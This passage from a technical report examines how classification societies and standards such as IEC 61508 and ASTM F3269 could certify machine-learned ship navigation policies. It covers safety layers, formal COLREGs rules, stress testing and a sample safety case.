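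They expect AI to enter control functions well before safety functions, because the standards for safety functions require much more evidence. A learned policy with a conventional safety layer divides the work the same way. But an offshore safety function rarely has to act, whereas a filter may correct the policy many times during a voyage. The filter then becomes part of normal control, so a society could reasonably ask for the higher standard of the fourth strategy.

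### ClassNK and the common position

The Japanese society ClassNK's *Guidelines for Automated/Autonomous Operation on ships* (2020) cover development, installation and operation. A 2025 revision added an annex with detailed requirements for autonomous navigation systems, according to *Introduction to the ClassNK guidelines for autonomous navigation systems* (Autonomous Ship Conference, 2025). The annex includes simulation methods for evaluating the systems' main functions, including one that tests how the system controls the ship's manoeuvres.

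In an interview published by ABB as *Preparing for autonomy*, ClassNK expected software updates on autonomous ships to work much as they do on other ships, where the supplier contacts the user and the user follows its instructions. That process is adequate for a corrected display or a new chart format. A retrained policy would also need new test results, because retraining could unintentionally change its behaviour in some encounters.

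The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) could bring the societies' requirements closer together. It adopts unified requirements, which its members build into their own rules, and non-binding recommendations. In 2017 it found that 191 of its resolutions require a person on board.

IACS's position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* calls the lack of clear requirements the primary obstacle to autonomous ships. IACS argues that classification societies cannot clearly define what to verify without specific requirements for hardware and software. It is preparing recommendations on risk assessment and on communications, and a joint working group is studying autonomous navigation. The paper does not mention machine learning.

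| Document | Does it address learned decisions? | Does it ask for an independent safety function? | Does it allow learning after deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas, NI692 | Yes, including reinforcement learning | It asks for fall-backs, fail-safes and circuit breakers, but not for independence | Yes, under continuous expert supervision |
| DNV, CG-0264 and AROS | It classifies ships by the human role, whatever the software | It asks for a response to abnormal events, with details depending on the risks | The published scope has no separate provision |
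| DNV, RP-0665 and RP-0671 | Yes, for several industries | It depends on the requirements for each system | Yes, with new assurance as often as the system changes |
| ClassNK, 2025 revision | It covers autonomous navigation, and the published summary does not single out learning | The summary does not mention one | The summary does not mention it |
| IACS position paper | No | No | No position |

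Lloyd's Register, ABS, the Korean Register and China Classification Society each publish their own documents on autonomous ships. There is no common requirement for learned components, so a developer cannot assume that one society will accept evidence that satisfied another.

### What societies have approved

A ship may use machine learning to recognise vessels in camera images, predict their movements or choose its own course. A classification society's approval of a learned detector would be weak evidence that it would accept a learned navigation policy, because the detector can be used alongside radar and a human lookout, whereas the policy determines what the ship does.

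ClassNK has issued a technology qualification statement for ARS, software that predicts the movements of a ship and those nearby and plans how to avoid collisions and groundings. Its developers intended to use it in demonstrations on a Japanese container ship and an island passenger ferry. ClassNK used version 1.0 of its guidelines to evaluate the software's novelty, assess its risks and test it in simulation. ClassNK's announcement does not identify any part of ARS as learned, so it does not show that ClassNK has accepted a learned policy.

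The approvals DNV has announced are for earlier stages or other functions. In June 2024 DNV gave Kongsberg Maritime an approval in principle for moving a key role from a ship to a control centre ashore. In 2026 DNV and the shipbuilder Fassmer agreed to work towards an approval in principle for uncrewed naval vessels under AROS. They plan to review the vessels' planned operations, qualify new technology and draw up a route to certification. It is not clear from the announcement whether a neural network will steer the vessels.

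## Does a verified safety layer make the whole system certifiable?

A verified safety layer makes a learned policy much easier to certify, but it is not enough by itself to certify the whole system. Aviation already has a standard that allows unverifiable software if verified components can detect its mistakes and take over. This approach covers less at sea, because other vessels can block the fallback's escape route and the COLREGs require more than avoiding collisions. Certification therefore also needs evidence that the policy meets every requirement the layer does not enforce.

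### The argument

The case for the hybrid design runs roughly as follows.

1. Engineers can write down the safety requirements as exact conditions.
2. The safety layer enforces those conditions whatever the policy does.
3. The layer is simple enough to verify.
4. The layer is independent of the policy, so one fault cannot defeat both.
5. The policy therefore needs only the evidence that ordinary software needs.

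On a real ship, each of the first four statements is only partly true. If they were completely true, the conclusion would follow, because even a policy that gave random commands could not endanger the ship.

### Protecting a plant from its control system

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a similar division of work. A chemical plant may use an ordinary control system if a separate safety function closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers give the safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much it must reduce risk, and develop it to that level. They can develop the control system less strictly if it is independent of the safety function and their safety analysis assumes only limited reliability from it. On a ship, the learned policy would correspond to the control system and the safety layer to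 the safety function.

The standard measures reliability on two scales. If a safety function is needed at most once a year, SIL 2 means it fails on fewer than one in 100 demands. If it is needed more often, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A filter that corrects the policy several times a voyage belongs on the second scale. If 100 ships each spend 6,000 hours a year under way, a filter that only just met SIL 2 could fail dangerously about once every 20 months across the fleet.

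A plant's safety function usually has its own sensor and valve, and it removes the danger by shutting the process down. A ship's safety filter uses the same rudder and engine as the policy, and stopping in traffic can create a new danger. The standard's 2010 edition also recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Under this scheme, a learned component could therefore steer the ship, but a designer would struggle to justify using one as the safety function.

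### Aviation's standard for untrusted functions

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, comes closer to the problem on a ship. The standards organisation ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It applies to a "complex function", meaning any function that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as one based on machine learning. Four trusted components surround this function. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a recovery function supplies a safe alternative command, and a switch passes on exactly one command at a time. This is the Simplex architecture with an explicit check on the incoming data.

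The standard requires the designer to work out where the protection applies. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the sets of situations in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R₁, R₂ and so on the sets in which each recovery function can keep the vehicle safe. The coverage is

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

where ∪ combines sets and ∩ keeps only what they have in common.

Suppose a ship's monitor works in waves of up to 3 metres. The ship has two fallbacks, a turn that needs a channel at least 600 metres wide and a position hold that needs a current below 1 knot. In calm water, in a 300-metre channel with a 2-knot current, the monitor would detect a bad command but neither fallback could correct it, so those conditions are outside the system's coverage. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the draft of the 2021 edition, gives the designer two remedies for such a gap: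 develop another monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation there. A ship's designer could use the same calculation of coverage to set the operational design domain that the MASS Code calls for.

The calculation is harder in traffic. The F-16's ground-collision system, one of the standard's examples, protects against terrain, which doesn't move. A ship's coverage can disappear within minutes if a third vessel moves into the water the fallback needs. The standard allows limits to change during operation but notes that they may need an extra margin. The ship's system would also have to predict the loss of coverage early enough to slow down or hand over control.

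Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted components need the same level of assurance as the complex function would have needed without them. If a wrong steering command could sink the ship, the monitor and fallback must meet the strictest level. The designer saves effort only if these components are easier to verify than the network. The paper also warns against reading the standard as a way to certify the controller, which remains unassured even though the protected operation becomes acceptable.

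Under the standard, this separation is partly meant to let designers upgrade the complex function with little change to the original approval. A shipping company would like to retrain a policy in the same way, but under the MASS Code, major software changes can require another survey. An Administration could use the aviation approach to limit that survey to the parts that retraining might affect, including how often the fallback has to act.

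### Can the requirements be written down?

Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, doubt that any automation can handle every encounter under the present COLREGs. The rules generally cover two ships at a time and rely on good seamanship, so the right action can depend on what another officer will do. They consider object detection and classification the most suitable tasks for AI because these are more constrained. They think the automation should detect when it is approaching its limits and alert a person in time, and that a rule-based system would probably do this best. Approval would then depend largely on whether the system can do so.

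This would be much easier to approve than a system that had to handle everything, but rule-based logic can detect only the limits that somebody has listed. Christensen and colleagues later used harbour scenes with divers' flags and burning boats, which such a list could easily omit. Murray and colleagues also suggest measuring a neural network's own uncertainty. In one method, the software runs the network several times on the same input, leaving out randomly chosen weights each time. If the outputs differ widely, a person takes over. The runs can agree on a wrong answer, so an assessor would still have to test how often that happens.

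*Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance* (Costello and Xu, 2023) tries to specify a narrower problem completely. In this problem, a US Navy vessel crossing an ocean without human supervision meets one other ship in good visibility. Costello and Xu consulted senior officers and observed a seven-month deployment, then turned the COLREGs into a state machine similar to Krasowski and Althoff's statechart. The vessel's software may behave non-deterministically until an encounter requires action. The other ship must pass at least 3 nautical miles ahead, 2 to the side or 1 astern, a rule of thumb used by cautious captains.

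Costello and Xu checked the resulting procedure by hand against ten questions from the Navy's navigation exams, and it gave the right answers. They also applied it to the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* and the container ship *ACX Crystal*, which killed seven sailors. The *Fitzgerald* should have given way but did not. Its crew had detected the *ACX Crystal* 12 nautical miles away, which left roughly 20 minutes to act, and the procedure would have called for a turn.

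These checks show that the procedure assigns the right duties in familiar cases, but they do not test a ship's sensors, steering or software. An exam is also weaker evidence about a program than about an officer, because the officer has years of experience that the questions only sample, while a program may fail when a detail changes.

Costello and Xu say that their analysis falls short of formal verification, and their published table of transitions has two gaps that software checking every path through the state machine would find quickly. First, the only event listed for leaving the stand-on mode is a manoeuvre by the other ship. Taken literally, this means the vessel would hold its course indefinitely if the other ship did nothing, although the accompanying text makes clear that it should act. Second, the table lists no transition out of the mode for harmless ships if one of them turns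 towards the vessel.

Krasowski and Althoff proved that their statechart follows their formal rules, but the COLREGs do not settle conflicts among several ships. Engineers can therefore specify a useful part of the COLREGs today, mainly for two ships in open water.

The layer can enforce just a minimum distance and the clearest duties, and leave the rest of what a good officer would do to the policy or a person. But this weakens the conclusion that the policy needs only ordinary evidence. With a last-moment filter like the one for Cybership II, for example, an assessor would need separate evidence that the policy gives way in time.

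### Is the layer simple, and is it independent?

A predictive safety filter relies on a general-purpose solver that may contain far more code than the rest of the layer. Critics can fairly ask why an assessor should trust the solver more than the neural network.

The designer can verify the solver's result instead of the solver, as Black-Box Simplex does. Checking the distances for a 50-step plan among 20 obstacles takes 1,000 comparisons. An assessor then has to trust the checker, the stored backup plan, the model of the ship and the information about other vessels, but not the solver. A quadratic program for a barrier filter is simpler still, and a checker can test its solution in the same way.

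The information about other vessels is the hardest part to verify. If a neural network is the only component that can recognise a small wooden boat, the safety layer depends on that opaque network even when its own code is simple. This is a problem for the proposal to use AI mainly for perception, because a perception error can mislead both the policy and the filter. Under the aviation standard, unassured data must pass through the input manager. The manager's consistency checks could reject data that shows a ship jumping half a mile in a second, but they could not add a boat that no sensor reported.

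Designers of safety monitors have traditionally avoided learned components for this reason, which limits how well the monitors perform. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit a major bottleneck for autonomous systems and derives conditions under which a monitor can use a learned component's output and keep its formal guarantee.

A ship might let the neural network add obstacles to the radar's list but never remove any. If the network missed an obstacle, the ship would still have as much information as with radar alone. False detections could still do harm, because an imaginary boat might appear to block the only escape route from a real one. The designer would have to limit how much space false detections can take up, or let the fallback distinguish between confirmed and unconfirmed obstacles.

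### What must the policy still prove?

Even a good safety layer will sometimes fail, and the policy's quality determines how often that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the policy gives one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, an uncaught one occurs about once in a million hours. If the policy gives one every 10 hours, an uncaught one occurs about once in 10,000 hours, or less than two years of sailing, which makes the ship 100 times as dangerous with the same layer. ASTM accordingly advises designers not to use the protection as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

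Frequent interventions are also a problem, because the fallback may end up doing most of the navigation. In Krasowski and Althoff's design, the policy has a real choice during an encounter only when the ship must give way, so the shield and the emergency controller make most of the important decisions.

A safety layer that intervenes often helps certification in one respect, since rule-based components are easier to inspect. But an assessor would have to judge them as the ship's navigator rather than as a rarely used backup. Replacing the learned policy with a simple rule for choosing among the permitted turns would show what the policy contributes and whether it is worth the extra work of approval. The aviation standard recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms beforehand, which would at least help identify a layer that intervenes too often.

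The MASS Code's explainability provision may also apply to a policy whose commands all pass through a filter. Researchers disagree about whether regulators should want explanations. In *VerifAI*, a 2024 study by the German institute Fraunhofer CML with the country's maritime and hydrographic agency, Koch, Stach and colleagues leave explanation out of their certification method. They argue that manufacturers need to know how a system reaches its decisions, while regulators need to know whether the decisions are right. Murray and colleagues value explanations because a remote operator has to understand the situation before taking over, but they add that an explanation the operator cannot follow may make matters worse.

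Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different users. A regulator can judge a manoeuvre without knowing which weights produced it. An officer supervising the ship needs to know which vessel it is giving way to and where it will go next, and a predictive filter can display the planned track and the vessel constraining that track. Neither argument would satisfy an Administration that read the Code strictly.

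### Certification by testing

Koch and colleagues make the most direct case for certifying learned systems by their performance. They propose adding a module to the EU's approval procedure for marine equipment. The manufacturer divides the system into components, states exactly what inputs each one should handle, and agrees with the authority on measurements and pass marks. The authority then tests each component without looking inside. It can create artificial test images to get data that the manufacturer did not use in development.

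The method covers only frozen models, and a changed model or environment can require a new audit. It suits the study's main example, a hypothetical camera system that recognises ships and measures their bearings, because each image has a correct answer and the authority can count mistakes. A steering policy is harder to assess because several manoeuvres may be acceptable, and a command that looks sensible now may cause trouble ten minutes later. Testing components separately can also miss problems that arise when they work together.

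Later work has moved towards testing the complete system. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues at DNV, 2025) describes software that generates encounters, simulates the ship's response, scores it and uses the result to choose harder encounters. A human tester supervises the process, examines odd results and tries situations the software may have overlooked. The researchers expect testers to take on some of navigators' current responsibility, because testers' judgement will help decide how the ship behaves in service.

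Testing still needs a standard of comparison. Autonomous ships are supposed to be as safe as conventional ones, but Vasanthan and colleagues point out that human navigation is difficult to measure, so there is no clear baseline. They also describe the problem of rare events. A test campaign should find the encounters that a ship would meet within months, but some arise only once in a century of operation. Test results alone cannot establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, so an assessor eventually has to make that judgement.

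Zheng and colleagues (2026) put less weight on tests of the learned model alone, because good scores do not show that the integrated system behaves correctly. They also argue that proofs help only if engineers connect a component's proved properties to the requirements of the whole system. In their scheme, engineers use testing to find ways the system can fail and to help set the runtime monitor's thresholds. This is more realistic than relying on testing alone to establish safety.

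### Searching for failures automatically

Random simulation produces mostly harmless encounters. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second policy to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that later became an international standard. The researchers looked for the most likely ways two or three aircraft could nearly collide, and reported them to the development team before the system was approved.

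*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the method to ships. The simulation connects separate models of the hull, engine, steering and collision-avoidance system. The search uses only some of the models' inputs and outputs, so a manufacturer could submit its software without revealing the code.

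The search controls two other ships, each of which can choose up to five new waypoints during an encounter. It tries to steer them into the ship under test. If a run ends without a collision or another failure, the search receives a penalty based on

−log(1 + distance outside the collision zone)

Before scaling, the penalty is about 6.9 for missing the zone by 1,000 metres and about 4.6 for missing it by 100 metres, so the search learns from near misses. Other terms reward interception courses and discourage abrupt turns, which keeps the tracks fairly realistic.

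The system under test was deliberately simple. It halved the throttle, turned to starboard by a fixed angle and could respond to only one ship at a time, so the researchers knew it had a weakness. They trained the search on 100 traffic situations, and the search then caused a collision in 68 of them. Across five separate training runs, the number of situations with a collision ranged from 64 to 69. Each run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

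The attacking ships were trying to hit the ship under test, and their reward did not require them to obey the COLREGs, so the 68% does not estimate how often that ship would collide in service. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable for any controller. Müller and colleagues' search for violations was fairer in this respect, because the other ship had to meet its own obligations.

The most useful result for certification came when Sitorus and colleagues changed the system to turn to port instead of starboard. The existing search then caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations. After further training on both versions, it caused them in 55. An assessor who reused the old search would have concluded that the update made the ship much safer, when the attacks had mostly been designed for the old behaviour. The same could happen after a company retrains a learned policy, so the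 search needs retraining too.

A search that finds no collision is also weak evidence of safety. In one situation, two of the three learning algorithms the researchers tried found no collision, but the third found one by making a much sharper turn. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) states that neither stress testing nor random simulation guarantees performance, because they may not cover every scenario. Random simulation can estimate a failure rate, but only if engineers have a good statistical model of the encounters that occur in service.

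Stress testing complements a safety layer. A proof covers every command the policy might give as long as its assumptions hold, and stress testing can be used to search for situations in which they do not. The search could vary sensor errors, currents and message timing as well as the other ships' tracks. Sitorus and colleagues tested a simple conventional system, and Müller and colleagues tested a learned policy without a safety layer. An assessor would get much more relevant evidence from such a search on a learned policy with its filter and fallback attached.

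### A sample safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS, a framework with ready-made patterns for claims about machine learning. The argument for a learned component typically covers its data, design, training and tests. A ship's safety case also needs claims about the safety layer and the people who supervise it.

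On an imaginary 100-metre cargo ship with a master on board, a frozen policy may steer in open coastal water in good visibility, when no more than one other ship is within six nautical miles. The crew steer at all other times. A COLREGs shield restricts the policy's choices, a predictive filter checks the distance to the other ship, and a conventional planner serves as the fallback. The main claim is that, in the conditions where the policy may steer, the ship is at least as safe as a similar ship under an officer's control.

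| Supporting claim | Evidence today | What exists or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The ship uses the policy only in the stated conditions | Partial | Visibility and known traffic are measurable, but an undetected ship would not count |
| The formal rules match the COLREGs | Partial | Rules exist for two ships, with a gap near head-on and a doubtful emergency turn |
| Every command the shield permits follows the formal rules | Yes, with assumptions | Krasowski and Althoff's proof needs exact measurements and an exact ship model |
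| A safe manoeuvre is always available | Partial | Trende and Ögren's proof covers one simplified obstacle and no steering lag |
| The ship model is accurate, whether loaded or empty | No | The ship needs its own trials, and the tests described earlier used small craft |
| The layer detects other ships independently of the policy | No | Larsen and Mathiassen showed how combined sensors can lose a vessel |
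| The software matches the proof and always finishes on time | Partial | Researchers have measured computing times but not proved a limit for the whole system |
| The policy gives way early and clearly | Partial | Müller and colleagues' improved policies met about 90% of duties in random encounters |
| The fallback does better than the policy when it takes over | No | Nobody has measured this for the proposed combination |
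| The master can take over before the situation becomes dangerous | Partial | Captains reported needing about three minutes, which the layer would have to provide |
| The complete ship is as safe as a conventional one | No | There is no agreed human baseline and no record from regular service |

The two-ship proof is relevant because the operating conditions are narrow. Those conditions also limit the benefit to the owner, because the policy would have to stop steering whenever a second ship came within six nautical miles. Allowing more traffic would require new rules for conflicting duties and a new proof.

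With this evidence, and once the builder had tested the individual systems, an Administration could reasonably consider trials under the Code's provisional certificate with an officer on watch. Those trials could supply the missing ship model and show how often the layer intervenes. They would not justify removing the officer until the builder had also shown that the layer can detect other ships when the policy's sensors miss them.
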